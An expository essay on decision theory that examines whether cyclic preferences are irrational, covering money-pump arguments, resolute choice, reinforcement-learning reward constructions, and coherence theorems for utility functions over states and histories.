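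In the Second-Order Approach, she keeps her ranking of the contracts, but a higher-order preference for being steadfast outweighs it. Gustafsson replies that anything that can outweigh her ranking is one of her overall preferences, and that decision theory is about those. The Fine-Grained Approach follows this advice by describing the outcomes in more detail. At the last offer, she chooses between A with her plan kept and B with her plan broken. She may prefer the former, even though she prefers B to A when no plan is involved. The description could also record whether she has paid for something she could have kept. She then never acts against a preference, and she can even accept Decision-Tree Separability, because the relevant facts about the past are part of the outcomes she can still reach.

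Gustafsson objects that such preferences are irrational. Having once decided on a plan is no reason to carry it out. Even when she adopted this plan, she would have preferred to take B if she ever reached the last offer. Gustafsson makes the same objection about exploitation. At the end of the dean's original scheme, she holds C and can no longer get A for free. Gustafsson sees no reason for her to care about that lost opportunity, because it is a sunk cost, like the price of a ticket for a film she isn't enjoying.

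At the first offer of the Upfront Money Pump, however, she has not lost anything yet. Gustafsson answers that she can foresee the loss. If she declines, she will go on to exchange A for C, so she should already treat A as a sunk cost.

### Whether the sunk-cost reply begs the question

The film-goer has good reason to ignore the price of her ticket, because the money is gone whether she stays or leaves, and staying won't improve the film. But this reasoning assumes that only her remaining options matter, which is very close to Decision-Tree Separability. Someone who rejects that principle can say that the lost chance of keeping A still matters. The blog post *On Money-Pump Arguments* similarly objects that Gustafsson's case against resolute choice relies on the principle that resolute agents reject.

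The complaint is only partly right. Gustafsson's points about ability and extra options would hold even if the past did matter. His objection to the Counter-Preferential Approach is more vulnerable, because he judges each choice by the agent's preferences among the remaining options, which is the standard in dispute. His argument against the Fine-Grained Approach needs a separate claim about what it is rational to care about, since an agent can take that approach without rejecting separability. Many people share his view of sunk costs, but people also care about finishing what they started, or about not rewarding someone who has tried to cheat them, and it isn't obvious that all of them are irrational.

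The first offer raises a further difficulty. Gustafsson holds that paying for something one could keep for free is irrational, but that paying for something one can no longer have for free need not be. He says that the academic pays for a contract she could have kept, meaning that she could have declined every offer, but he also tells her to treat A as already lost, relying on the prediction that she would not decline them all.

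He can reply that both statements are true, and that her cyclic preferences explain why she would not do what she could. This reply is consistent, but it assumes that she decides on each offer by what she prefers at the time. If she is resolute and would decline every offer, the prediction is false, and she has no reason to treat A as lost.

On the forum, Gustafsson adds that the wish to avoid money pumps cannot by itself justify a policy of refusal, because an agent can also avoid them by having preferences that meet the usual conditions. He was writing about agents who cannot compare some of their options, but the point applies equally to cycles. By the same reasoning, that wish cannot by itself justify giving up a cycle, since an agent can also avoid money pumps by sticking to a suitable plan. The money pump shows that combining cyclic preferences with choosing offer by offer causes trouble,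 but we need some other argument to decide which of the two to give up.

### Judging the series as a whole

One such argument is that rationality applies to a whole series of choices as well as to each choice in it. In *Preferences: What We Can and Can't Do with Them* (2024), Thoma develops this idea with the Uncovered-Choice Rule, which excludes an option only if the agent prefers some rival both to that option and to everything the option beats. This rule stopped the academic from planning to end up with A− in the dean's original scheme. Thoma applies it to everything the agent could end up with over a series of choices, and it again excludes A−, which looser rules for cyclic preferences would permit. So it is irrational for the agent to make a series of choices that she can foresee will end in A−, even if she prefers the chosen option at every step.

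This standard will sometimes require the agent to choose an option she likes less than the alternative. Thoma argues that this should not surprise anyone who accepts the rule for single choices, since a single choice among all three contracts already requires it. She can at least avoid an option that is worse than A and has no advantage over A in any other comparison.

Thoma was more pessimistic in her 2017 thesis, where she claimed that no rule based only on preferences between outcomes could permit C and exclude A−, because each beats one of the other options and loses to two. The counts are correct, but the Uncovered-Choice Rule also depends on which options each one beats. A beats A− and also beats C, the only option A− beats, so A− has no advantage over A. C beats B, and neither of the options that beat C also beats B. A rule can therefore treat C and A− differently using only preferences.

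The thesis also gives a deeper explanation of why an agent may set a preference aside. Instrumental rationality requires an agent to choose good means to her ends. Thoma argues that these ends are desires for particular things, such as more space or a shorter journey to work. A preference between complete outcomes only summarises those desires, and it can do so badly.

Her example is a tenant choosing among three flats at the same rent. Flat A has 40 square metres, a garden view and a 5-minute commute. Flat B has 70 square metres, a view of a lake and woods, and a 60-minute commute. Flat C has 100 square metres, a view of a brick wall and a 30-minute commute. In each pair, the tenant prefers the flat that is better in two of the three respects, so she prefers B to A, C to B and A to C.

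Suppose the tenant started with A, has moved to C, and can have A back for $25. She prefers paying for A to staying in C, but refusing wouldn't neglect her ends, because C is the largest flat and she wants space. If she pays, she is back in A with $25 less, and the loss serves none of her desires. Thoma holds that paying is irrational if she could have avoided the loss through choices that her desires supported at each step. But this doesn't make her cycle irrational, because she can keep all three preferences and avoid the loss by declining to act on one of them.

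This defence raises the question of whether the tenant really prefers paying for A to staying in C. If her desires support both options equally well, she may simply find them hard to compare. Thoma answers that several different rankings may summarise a person's desires equally well. The tenant may hold one of them and still do nothing wrong when she acts on another.

Chrisoula Andreou also thinks that cyclic preferences can be rational. In *Instrumental Rationality Revamped*, Andreou (2023) says that an agent who has them must sometimes show restraint to avoid a self-defeating pattern of choices.

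Others reject Decision-Tree Separability in all cases. They hold that an agent should follow the policy she would have wanted at the start, whatever has happened since. They call this updateless choice. *On Money-Pump Arguments* takes this view because there are problems in which agents succeed only by rejecting Decision-Tree Separability. The usual example is a traveller stranded in the desert. A driver who is a good judge of character offers her a lift, but only if he expects her to pay him when they reach town. Once she is in town, paying gains her nothing, but a traveller who would refuse to pay doesn't get the lift.

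The traveller's case is stronger than the academic's because the driver's decision depends on what he expects the traveller to do. *Preference-Revision and the Paradoxes of Instrumental Rationality* (MacIntosh 1992) discusses similar cases, in which a person's preferences or intentions affect how others choose. The dean, however, makes the same offers whatever the academic is like. A real dean might not bother to make offers to someone with a reputation for refusing them, which would give the policy of refusing a practical advantage, but that advantage disappears once the offers are certain to come.

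The traveller also knows at the start which policy she wants, because paying is better than dying in the desert. The academic would rather keep A than pay for it, but she has no favourite among A, B and C. If she chooses by the policy she would have wanted at the start, she can rule out A−, but this doesn't determine which of the three contracts she should aim for.

Whichever policy she adopts, she cannot work it out by backward induction, which solves a long series of choices in pieces and works only if the solution to each piece is the same whatever came before. *Implementing Resolute Choice Under Uncertainty* (Jaffray, 2013) treats resolute choice as cooperation between a person's successive selves, and proposes methods that avoid money pumps while keeping the calculations manageable. The paper concerns agents who depart from expected utility theory under uncertainty, but anyone who plans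 without separability faces the same difficulty.

### What is left of the preferences

If the academic never acts on her preference for B over A when it matters, it is doubtful that she has it. Rabinowicz writes that preferences and beliefs are supposed to determine how an agent acts, and that if this is their ultimate function, we can defend or criticise them by their practical results. A preference that had no effect on action could not be criticised in this way, but it would also be of no use to the agent.

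Her preferences still affect what she does. If she is offered only a choice between A and B, she takes B. To avoid exploitation in the Upfront Money Pump, she needs to act against only one preference, which can differ each time. Thoma similarly argues that cyclic preferences can guide most of an agent's choices if she makes exceptions where they would lead to exploitation. On Gustafsson's own account, a preference is a disposition to rank options mentally when comparing them, and someone can have such a disposition without acting on it.

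The number of exceptions she must make depends on what she counts as a single series. If she treats her whole career as one series, once she has given up a full professorship she can never pay to get one back, however much she comes to want it. That is a bad rule if her tastes have changed. To apply it sensibly, she has to remember her past preferences as well as her past holdings, and refuse to pay only when her preferences have stayed the same.

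Economists who define preference in terms of choice cannot describe her as acting against her preferences. If preferring B to A just means being disposed to choose B when both are available, she cannot prefer B and keep A. She takes B when the offer comes on its own but keeps A when the offer follows two others. By this definition she has no settled preference between A and B, because her choice depends on earlier offers.

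Thoma thinks the best argument for acyclic preferences uses this definition. Some people want their choice dispositions to stay the same over time and across situations. They have a reason to give up cyclic preferences, because an agent who escapes the money pump by making exceptions, or by revising her preferences for the occasion, has dispositions that vary with the situation. But instrumental rationality doesn't require anyone to want this stability, so Thoma concludes that it doesn't require everyone to have acyclic preferences.

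## An agent that moves from A to B to C to A without end

An agent can have stable choice dispositions and still cycle through the same states forever. Suppose an agent always moves from state A to B, from B to C, and from C back to A. The obvious explanation is that it prefers B to A, C to B and A to C, and many writers would add that it is wasting its time.

The usual example of such an agent is a traveller who takes taxis round three cities. In *Zut Allais!* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about rationality and AI, paraphrases a version by the computer scientist Steve Omohundro. The traveller prefers Oakland to San Francisco, San Jose to Oakland, and San Francisco to San Jose, so she spends a lot on fares. Omohundro's own version, in *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), uses Memphis, New York and Chicago. He claims that someone with such preferences will drive round in circles, using up time and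 energy, and never improve her situation by her own values.

The blogger nostalgebraist questions this diagnosis in *a confusion about preference orderings*, saying that the usual argument confuses what an agent prefers with what it will do. Nostalgebraist does not defend cyclic preferences and finds them rather silly.

### Preferring a state and moving to it

The post starts with an agent that has no preference cycle. It likes C best, then A, then B. It is in A and cannot go straight to C, but it can get there through B. If it can plan even slightly ahead, it should go to B, even though it prefers A.

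An agent that prefers one state to another will not always move to the state it prefers, as the example shows. People who discuss preferences often draw them as arrows, with an arrow from A to B meaning that the agent prefers B, and then tend to assume that the agent will never move against an arrow. But an arrow that means "prefers B" describes what the agent would choose if it could have either state and nothing happened afterwards, so a planner will sometimes have to move against it. The agent always follows an arrow that means "will move to B", but drawing that arrow requires knowing which moves are available. With this second meaning, the arrow between A and B in the example would have to change direction, because there is no direct route from A to C.

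nostalgebraist favours "prefers B". On the other reading, an agent that thought of a clever new plan with several steps would count as having changed its preferences, when it had only found a better way to satisfy them.

Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which programs learn from numerical rewards, has separate terms for things that the arrows do not distinguish. Suppose the agent receives a reward of 1 for each step it spends in A, 0 in B and 2 in C, and each step's reward counts 90% as much as it would have one step earlier.

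| State | Reward per step | Available moves | Value after planning | Policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | Stay, or go to B | 17.2 | Go to B |
| B | 0 | Stay, or go to C | 18 | Go to C |
| C | 2 | Stay | 20 | Stay |

The value of a state is the total reward the agent can expect from there if it plans well. Staying in C for good is worth 2/(1 − 0.9) = 20. B is worth 0 + 0.9 × 20 = 18, and A is worth 1 + 0.9 × 18 = 17.2, whereas staying in A for good would be worth only 10. So B has a higher value than A despite its lower reward. The agent's policy, which is what it does in each state, follows the values. A less patient agent might stay in A, because with these rewards the detour through B is worthwhile only if each step counts more than half as much as the one before.

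Watching an agent move in a circle doesn't tell us that its preferences are cyclic. Its policy is circular, but ordinary rewards can produce a circular policy. A night watchman goes round the same three doors all night because he can't guard them all at once. The available moves can also form a circle, but that is a fact about the map. Rewards and values can't form a circle, because they are numbers. On nostalgebraist's reading, a preference cycle is a cycle in what rewards are supposed to express, namely what the agent would like to have regardless of what it can reach. The standard formalism can't represent such a cycle.

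### A circle or a spiral

Suppose, though, that the agent really does have cyclic preferences and follows them. The post stipulates that a state includes everything the agent cares about. So when the agent gets back to A, it is exactly as well off by its own preferences as when it left, whether it has gone round once or 10,000 times.

Omohundro's traveller loses time and energy, but if she cares about those, a description of her state has to include them. The same is true of money. Suppose each move costs $1 and the agent starts in A with $10. It moves to B with $9, then to C with $8, then to A with $7. A with $10 and A with $7 are different states, and the agent prefers the one with more money. nostalgebraist pictures the agent's path as a corkscrew with the amount of money marked along its length.

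Even the spiral would be harmless if the agent could get from A with $7 back to A with $10 just by wishing for another $3, because that would only add one more step to the loop. The agent loses out only because it can't get the money back that way, which is a fact about the world and not about its preferences. An agent that knows this can plan to stop before it reaches A with $7.

An agent that cannot plan will lose its money, but nostalgebraist points out that the same agent would also do badly without a cycle. In the earlier example, it would stay in A and never reach C. On this view, the trouble comes from assuming that the agent cannot plan.

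This comparison is incomplete because an agent that has a utility function and takes only steps it likes can't end up in a state it likes less than the one it started in. It may miss a better state, but every step raises its utility. A commenter on the post suggests never ending up in a less-liked state as a minimum standard for short-sighted agents. Only a cycle lets an agent take a series of steps it likes and end up worse off by its own preferences, so lack of planning is only part of the explanation.

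Planning is not a complete defence either. The Upfront Money Pump of Gustafsson and Rabinowicz works on cyclic agents because they reason backward from later offers. And an agent can plan only for offers it expects. Another commenter imagines someone with a voucher for A on a certain future date. For that date she prefers B to A, C to B and A to C, however much cash she has. A stranger offers her a voucher for B in exchange for hers and a tiny sum, and she has no idea what offers will follow. If she should ever act on her preference for B over A, she should do so now, so she accepts. If similar offers of C and then A arrive later, she will have paid three times to end up with the voucher she started with.

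Gustafsson's argument does not cover the voucher holder, because she does not know the offers in advance. The commenter also concedes that an agent without cyclic preferences can lose money in a similar way if its expectations about future trades are persistently wrong. But the voucher holder made no false prediction, because she was in the common position of having no prediction to make.

### What a planner should aim at

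nostalgebraist concedes in a footnote that the defence takes the idea of planning for granted. The agent on the spiral should not go all the way to A with $7. It could stay in A with $10, or stop in B with $9 or C with $8, but like the academic it has no favourite among the three. A planner needs something to aim at, and these preferences don't supply it. The footnote suggests that this may be the real reason to avoid cyclic preferences, and adds that it is a different objection from the money pump. It would apply even if every move were free.

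The difficulty also affects an older defence of cyclic agents, the online post *Circular preferences don't lead to getting money pumped*. It describes an agent who prefers Y to X, Z to Y, and X to Z, and who would give up one unit of the less preferred good for 0.9 units of the other. Each available trade offers 0.95 units, so each looks attractive. But three trades turn one unit of X into 0.95³, or about 0.86 units, and after ten rounds of three trades only about 0.21 units are left. The post claims that an agent who foresees this will refuse the first trade.

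An agent that refuses to give up X for 0.95 units of Y may still prefer the 0.95 units of Y, in the sense that it would take them if no further trades were possible. One reader objects that such an agent doesn't value Y that highly, but this objection treats a preference as a prediction of what the agent will do.

A more serious problem is that the author expects to refuse the first trade but make the second and third. If foresight is a reason to refuse when holding X, it is also a reason when holding Y, because the two situations differ only in their labels. But if the agent would refuse to trade Y away, it can safely trade X for Y and keep it. The author partly recognises this, noting that an agent that could commit to a stopping point would trade once. A note later added to the post withdraws the question on the ground that how an agent with circular preferences would act is not well defined.

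Suppose the offers never end. In each state, the agent can stay or pay a small fee to move to the next state. It decides based only on its current state, and it correctly predicts its own later moves. There are eight possible rules for when to move, and they fall into four kinds.

| Rule | Why the agent would break it |
|---|---|
| Never move | In A, it could move to B and remain there, and it prefers B |
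| Move only from one state, such as A | In B, it could move to C and remain there, and it prefers C |
| Move from two states, such as A and B | In A, moving would take it through B to C, and it prefers A to C |
| Always move | It would pay fees forever, and would rather stay where it is |

The other rules of each kind fail for the same reason, since the cycle looks the same from every state. So the agent would not want to follow any rule of this sort at every point, given that it will follow the same rule later. An agent that ranks the three states doesn't have this problem. It keeps moving until it reaches its favourite, or stays put if its favourite isn't worth the fees.

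If the number of offers were fixed, the agent could reason backward from the last one, though it might then buy back what it started with, as in Rabinowicz's version of the dean's scheme. It could also commit itself at the outset, but it would still have no favourite stopping point. The footnote's objection is therefore stronger than the complaint about wasted money, at least against agents that decide afresh at each step. But it shows only that their preferences give incomplete guidance, since those preferences still rule out A with $7, just as the academic's ruled out A with a fee.

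A commenter on nostalgebraist's post thinks such an agent would plan differently, by giving each move a value and choosing the route with the largest total instead of judging where it will end up. If every move round the cycle counts as a gain larger than the fee, the agent should keep going forever, and the money it loses is what it pays for those gains. In the example without a cycle, it might not make the detour to C if the loss from moving from A to B outweighs the gain from moving from B to C.

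A comment on the older post compares circular preferences to a wheel. An agent's utility is the total angle the wheel has turned. After two full turns that angle is 4π, but the wheel looks just as it did at the start. Each small turn is an improvement, yet the agent's utility can't be a function of the wheel's position, because the same position would need infinitely many values. The gains from individual moves can be differences between numbers assigned to states only if the gains add up to zero around every loop. Every move from A to B to C to A is a gain, so the total is positive and no such numbers exist.

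There is nothing wrong with an agent that turns a wheel without end because it wants more turning. The same defense applies to an agent that moves from A to B to C to A only if it also cares about the moves themselves. A utility function can then represent its preferences, provided that the function ranks more than the agent's present state.

### Travellers with and without a destination

Yudkowsky accepts that running in circles is fine for someone who enjoys running. His objection applies to someone who is trying to achieve something. A driver who keeps going from San Jose to San Francisco to Oakland and back to San Jose cannot be interpreted as having a destination, and at least one of her choices must be failing to bring about the future she wants.

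Yudkowsky draws a stronger conclusion in a 2016 talk, transcribed in *AI Alignment* by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which he co-founded. He argues that if you are not going to spend a lot of money on rides in circles, your preferences must be ordered. That doesn't follow, because a traveller with cyclic preferences could also save her money by staying at home or stopping after one ride.

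Paying for the rides doesn't show that a traveller's preferences are cyclic, either. *Consistencies as meta-preferences*, a reply to the taxi example, describes someone who lives in Berkeley, works in San Francisco and likes to spend weekends in San Jose. She has good reason to keep going round, even though it takes time and money, because she wants to be in different cities at different times.

We can tell the commuter from the confused traveller by asking where each wants to be at a particular time. A commenter on nostalgebraist's post illustrates this with shirts. Someone who likes green shirts at weekends and red ones on weekdays may pay $1 to swap shirts every Saturday and every Monday. No one is exploiting him, because he gets the shirt he wants each day. But suppose that for next Monday alone he prefers yellow to red, green to yellow, and red to green. If he has a ticket for a red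 shirt on Monday, he may exchange it for a yellow ticket, then for a green one, and then pay $1 to get the red ticket back. He will wear the same shirt on Monday as he would have without trading, but have $1 less.

This test makes the taxi example more precise, but applying it requires knowing what the traveller wants at each time, which her journeys alone may not reveal. *Consistencies as meta-preferences* argues that we also need to know which of her preferences she wants to keep. Someone whose favourite film depends on her mood may not want to get rid of her moods, although she might like more control over them. If the traveller looked at her week and endorsed it, that would be a reason to treat her changing wishes as part of what she values. But if we treated every mood and habit this way, we could never describe anyone as inconsistent.

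The commenter with the shirts concludes that preferences should rank whole histories of the world, including what happens at each time. An agent that pays to keep cycling forever may then like that history best. nostalgebraist replies that this makes the theory nearly empty. Nobody chooses between two complete accounts of the rest of their life. If people ranked only such accounts, their wishes could change senselessly from moment to moment without violating any rule. Money-pump arguments would also make no sense, since they assume an agent that makes several choices using the same preferences.

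The commenter suggests grouping histories by the few features the agent cares about, such as the colour of Monday's shirt and the amount of money left. The agent can then make a series of choices that affect those features, so money pumps make sense again. Even an agent that likes going in circles may be vulnerable to one. Someone could offer it choices about what it will do next week, with going round the cycle as one option. If its preferences among those options were cyclic, it could lose money by trading among them.

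## The same agent with a memory: when a utility function exists again

If an agent goes from A to B to C and back to A because it prefers each state to the one before, no utility function over the three states can represent its preferences. But its movements don't prove that it has those preferences, and a utility function may still fit the movements if it depends on more than the agent's current state. The obvious addition is a record of the past. How much the agent has to remember depends on whether the function evaluates the state the agent has reached or adds up rewards along the way.

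Suppose that at every step the agent can stay where it is or move to the next state in the cycle, and that it always moves.

### Rewards for being somewhere

Suppose first that at each step the agent receives a reward that depends only on its current state. If the three rewards differ, circling cannot be optimal. Once in the state with the highest reward, the agent can get that reward at every step by staying, whereas circling takes it through at least one state with a lower reward.

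The rewards used earlier were 1 in A, 0 in B and 2 in C, with each step's reward counting 90% as much as the previous step's. Staying in C is worth 20. Circling from C brings 2, 1 and 0 repeatedly, which is worth (2 + 0.9 × 1 + 0.81 × 0)/(1 − 0.9³), or about 10.7. Staying in the state with the highest reward always beats circling unless all three rewards are equal. If they are equal, every way of behaving is optimal, so the rewards don't explain why the agent circles.

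The night watchman keeps going round three doors because each door becomes less safe the longer he leaves it unchecked. His reward depends on when he last checked each door as well as on where he is standing, so he is not a counterexample, though he may look like one.

### Counting the moves

The agent now has a memory that records n, the number of moves it has made. It starts in A with n = 0, moves to B with n = 1 and to C with n = 2, and returns to A with n = 3. It never returns to the same memory state, so the utility function u = n fits its movements. Each move raises its utility by 1, and staying leaves it unchanged. For any deadline, the agent gets the most utility by moving at every step until then.

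The utilities can also stay below a fixed limit. For example, the function u = 1 − 1/(n + 1) takes the values 0, 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on. It never reaches 1, and it ranks the memory states in the same order.

However, neither function represents the agent's original preferences. The agent prefers B with n = 1 to A with n = 0, but it also prefers A with n = 3 to B with n = 1. It has no general preference for B over A, because it cares only about the count. If it pays a small fee for each move, it is buying a higher count that it did not already have and so could not have kept for free. We can subtract the fees from n and still have a utility function. By the earlier backward induction argument, a finite series of offers without chance events then cannot make the agent pay for something it could have kept.

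Real memories are finite. A memory of k bits can hold 2^k different records, so the agent has at most 3 × 2^k memory states, or 768 with 8 bits. After 768 moves it has been in 769 states, counting the first, so at least one must be a repeat. If every move had raised the agent's utility, that state would have a higher utility than itself. The same contradiction rules out a utility function for a cycle of three options.

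For example, an 8-bit counter counts up to 255 and then returns to 0. After 256 moves the counter is back at 0, but the agent is in B, because 256 is one more than a multiple of 3. After 512 moves the counter is at 0 and the agent is in C, and after 768 moves both are back where they started, with the counter at 0 and the agent in A. An agent that wanted the counter to be as high as possible would stop at 255. If the counter stayed at 255 instead of returning to 0, further moves would neither help nor harm the agent.

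This limit matters only if the agent has to keep moving forever. At one move a second, a 24-bit memory has enough states for utility to keep rising for more than 18 months, and a 64-bit memory has enough for more than a trillion years.

### Paying for each move

Counting requires so much memory because the agent's present memory state has to reflect everything it has gained so far. If we add up rewards over time instead, the agent needs to remember only its previous state. Suppose it receives 1 whenever it has just gone from A to B, from B to C or from C to A, and nothing otherwise. With each step's reward again counting 90% as much as the one before, circling is worth

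1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10.

Staying is worth 0. Any other way of behaving misses the reward on at least one step, so circling is the only optimal policy.

The agent's memory states now repeat every three moves, but this creates no contradiction, because the rewards still to come are worth 10 from every state. The agent gains from the moves themselves, as one commenter on nostalgebraist's post proposed, rather than from reaching better states. If each move carries a fee worth 0.2 on the same scale, the net gain per move is 0.8 and circling is worth 8. The agent would have a reason to stop only if the fee reached 1.

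An agent like this pays fees forever and gets a reward for each move in return. It moves in the same way as an agent with cyclic preferences, so we can't tell them apart by watching them move. We could instead offer the agent a choice between two of the three states, on the condition that it stays permanently in the one it picks. An agent rewarded for moving would be indifferent, since it could make no more moves in either state. An agent with cyclic preferences would choose B over A, C over B and A over C.

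### A utility function for any behaviour

Rewards can fit any other behaviour just as easily. Rohin Shah, a researcher in AI safety, gives a general construction that starts with a complete description of what an agent would do after every possible history. The agent gets a reward of 1 at each step where it does what the description specifies, and 0 otherwise. The agent maximises its total reward, because it earns 1 at every step and any other behaviour would earn less.

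The construction needs a small change if some actions end the process, because an agent might then do better by departing from the description once to keep the process going and collect more rewards later. Giving the agent no rewards after its first departure removes this incentive.

The same point applies to behaviour we have only observed. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* explains that any history of behaviour is consistent with a utility function over histories that rates that history above all others. So such a function exists for a robot that only twitches, and for an agent that circles on weekdays and stays put at weekends.

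For this reason, critics say that if a utility function can rank whole histories, the claim that an agent has one is empty. The claim is then true of every possible behaviour, so it doesn't help us predict any of it. Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, examines the dispute in *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019) and concludes that Shah is broadly right, although he thinks the issue is more complex than Shah suggests. Ngo later lost confidence in two of the definitions he had used but still stood by the main argument.

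The criticism is fair when applied to the claim that some utility function exists, but a particular function can still make predictions that could be false. For example, the short rule that assigns 1 to each move round the cycle predicts that the agent will pay any fee below 1 to keep moving and will not care which state we leave it in permanently. Shah's function makes no such predictions, because we can't write it down until we know how the agent would respond to each fee and each offer.

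### Utility at the end of the journey

We can also give the claim content by limiting what the function can rank. In *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem*, John Wentworth and David Lorell consider an agent that acts for a fixed number of steps. At each step, its current state and action fully determine the next state. Its action may depend on the time as well as its state. Only the final state has any value.

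They ask which policies are optimal for some assignment of values to the final states. They exclude assignments that give every final state the same value, because every policy is optimal for those.

If the policy leads from some state at some time to final state X when the agent could have reached Y, the policy reveals X to be at least as good as Y. The theorem is that chains of these comparisons lead from every final state to every other if and only if the policy is optimal only for utility functions that give all final states the same value.

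To prove it, suppose first that a policy is optimal for some values of the final states. Working back from the end, we can calculate the best final value that the agent can still reach from each state at each time. An optimal policy always keeps the best value within reach, so if the agent ends in X when it could have ended in Y, X must be worth at least as much as Y. If a chain of these comparisons leads from X to Y and another leads back, X and Y have equal values. If such chains connect every pair of final states, all the values are equal.

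Now suppose that some pair is not connected in both directions. We put two final states in the same group whenever chains connect them both ways, which gives at least two groups. Comparisons between groups can't run in a circle, because all the groups on that circle would then be one group. So we can number the groups from worst to best in a way that agrees with every comparison. From every position, the policy ends in a state whose number is at least as high as any other it could have reached. The policy is therefore optimal for values that are not all the same.

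The circling agent's last step is enough to apply the theorem. From A it could stay, but it goes to B, so B must be worth at least as much as A. In the same way, C must be worth at least as much as B, and A at least as much as C. All three values are therefore equal, and the agent can have only a constant utility over its final state. (Wentworth and Lorell build their proof mainly on pairs of contradictory choices, and treat a longer circle such as this one as a further inconsistency.)

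Their own example is an agent that can get from any state to any other in a single step but always stays where it is. It too must value all the states equally, or it would leave the worse ones. The theorem therefore counts against never moving as much as against always moving. An agent that prefers some final states to others would make sure it was in its favourite at the end, if it could get there in time.

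The result also allows for small mistakes. Suppose the agent always gets within ε of the best final value it could reach. If it has at least two steps left, it can reach all three states, and it ends in each of them from some starting state. So the values of A, B and C cannot differ by more than ε.

Much depends on the assumption that the agent gets no reward along the way. Wentworth and Lorell note that if we can choose the rewards at earlier steps freely, any policy is optimal for some set of rewards. Rewarding the circling agent for each move was an example. They think that people who call coherence an empty idea usually misunderstand what it means. In their view, asking whether an agent is coherent means asking whether it maximises a utility function over something specific, such as the state of the world at a much later time. They compare this to physics, where freely placed electric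 charges can produce a field of any shape, but a field in a vacuum is much more restricted.

But the final state must be specified as carefully as the rewards. If it includes n, the circling agent can have the utility function u = n again, since moving at every step gives it the highest count it could have reached. Similarly, a taxi's odometer records the distance travelled, so a traveller who rides in circles all year may be maximising a function of how the world is on 31 December. If the final state includes only an 8-bit counter that returns to 0, and the policy has to be optimal from every memory state, the utility function must again be constant. This is because each of the 768 memory states must be at least as good as the one before it, all the way round the cycle, so they must all be equally good.

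A commenter on the post similarly objects that any short-sighted agent can be redescribed as a long-term planner, and vice versa, unless we restrict which features of the world count. Someone replied that the theorem needs only a notion of distance in space and time. The odometer seems to support the commenter, because its reading at the end of the year is as far away in time as anything else the traveller might care about.

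The same commenter objects that the theorem assumes values over final states from the start. Most coherence arguments begin with preferences and try to establish that a utility function exists, and they need money pumps for that step. Wentworth and Lorell don't need money pumps because they skip it. So their theorem shows that someone who cares only about the final state, and values some final states more than others, should not circle, but it doesn't give the circling agent a reason to care about the final state.

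The theorem also assumes that the agent always knows what state it is in. If it doesn't, the proof fails, because the agent can't choose by comparing the values of states it can't identify. It may also have reasons to act that the theorem doesn't cover, such as leaving itself information for later.

### Cycles among histories

Shah's construction fits a utility function to what an agent does, but the agent's preferences among histories may still form a cycle. For example, the man with the shirt tickets, from the discussion of nostalgebraist's post, prefers yellow to red, green to yellow, and red to green for next Monday. These are preferences over histories, grouped by the colour of Monday's shirt and the money he has left, but a series of trades can still leave him with the red ticket he started with and $1 less.

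If he saw these trades coming, he could stop early. But the Upfront Money Pump also works with tickets. The seller first asks him for $1 to leave him with his red ticket. If he refuses, the seller offers green and then yellow. He expects to end up with green if he refuses, and he prefers red to green even after paying $1, so he pays to keep the ticket he already has.

His behaviour, like any behaviour, still maximises some utility function over histories. For example, a function could assign 1 to the history in which he pays the seller at the first offer, and 0 to all others. But that function doesn't match his preferences. It ranks paying $1 and wearing red on Monday above wearing red without paying, while he prefers wearing red without paying. So the existence of such a function doesn't show that he has lost nothing. To tell whether he has, we need to know his own preferences among histories,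 including ones he never brings about.

This assumes that his past trades don't affect what he now prefers. If he regarded a red shirt he had traded away and bought back as a different outcome from one he had kept, these three preferences would no longer form a cycle. Whether he can reasonably draw that distinction is a separate question.

### Tastes that depend on the past

The past sometimes affects what people like. A song may become more enjoyable over the first few hearings and then tiresome. In *History-dependent Preferences*, Dolgopolov, Karos and Lehrer (2026) study agents who can compare choosing one option after one history with choosing another option after a different history. If these comparisons are complete and transitive, there is a utility function over pairs of options and histories.

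There are infinitely many such pairs, because histories can have any finite length, but they can be arranged in a numbered list. Completeness and transitivity guarantee a utility function on any set that can be listed this way. They do not guarantee one on every infinite set, and the standard counterexample uses pairs of real numbers, which cannot be listed.

Further conditions determine the form of the function. Suppose that repeating a history several times, or reordering the choices in it, does not change how attractive an option is afterward. Dolgopolov and colleagues prove that the option's value then depends only on the share of the agent's past choices that went to each option. If it also does not matter which other options the agent chose, the value depends only on the option's own share. If the agent has a taste for variety, choosing an option once more never makes it more attractive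 and may make it less so.

A taste for variety can make an agent cycle through states A, B and C. Suppose the value of being in a state at the next step is 1 minus the share of its history that the agent has spent there. When the agent starts in A, staying is worth 0 and moving to B is worth 1, so it moves to B. It has now spent half its history in A and half in B, so staying is worth 1/2 and moving to C is worth 1. Once it moves to C, it has spent a third of its history in each state, so staying and moving are both worth 2/3. If it breaks ties by moving to A, it repeats the cycle, with another tie each time it reaches C.

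This function can fit endless circling because the agent's utility does not have to rise at each step. The values of its choices approach 2/3. However, the agent looks only one step ahead. Dolgopolov and colleagues likewise study what someone prefers at a given point in a history, not how she plans, so their results don't establish how such an agent would deal with a series of offers it could foresee.

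### From histories back to rewards

A function that assigns a number to every history is awkward to use, because an agent may have to consult its whole past before each step. Researchers in reinforcement learning have therefore asked when preferences over histories can be expressed as rewards for single steps. Their interest comes from the reward hypothesis, the computer scientist Richard Sutton's claim that all goals can be understood as maximising the expected total of a single numerical reward.

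*Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh, 2022) and *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) both start with preferences over lotteries whose prizes are histories. Both assume John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's four axioms for expected utility. Preferences must be complete and transitive. Independence requires that mixing two lotteries with the same chance of a third does not change which of the two the agent prefers. Continuity requires that if one lottery is at least as good as a second, and the second at least as good as a third, some mixture of the first and third is exactly as good as the second. Preferences meet all four axioms exactly when some utility function over prizes has an expected value that ranks lotteries in the agent's order of preference.

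Bowling and colleagues point out that these axioms already let us define a kind of reward for each step, as the amount by which the step raises the utility of the history so far. These rewards add up to the utility of the whole history, but calculating one of them may require remembering the entire past.

The circling agent is an easy case because, if u = n, each move adds 1 to its utility, whatever came before. So, ignoring the discount, counting the moves and rewarding each move by 1 express the same utility function. The agent needs an ever larger memory to know its total, but it can work out its latest reward from its last step alone.

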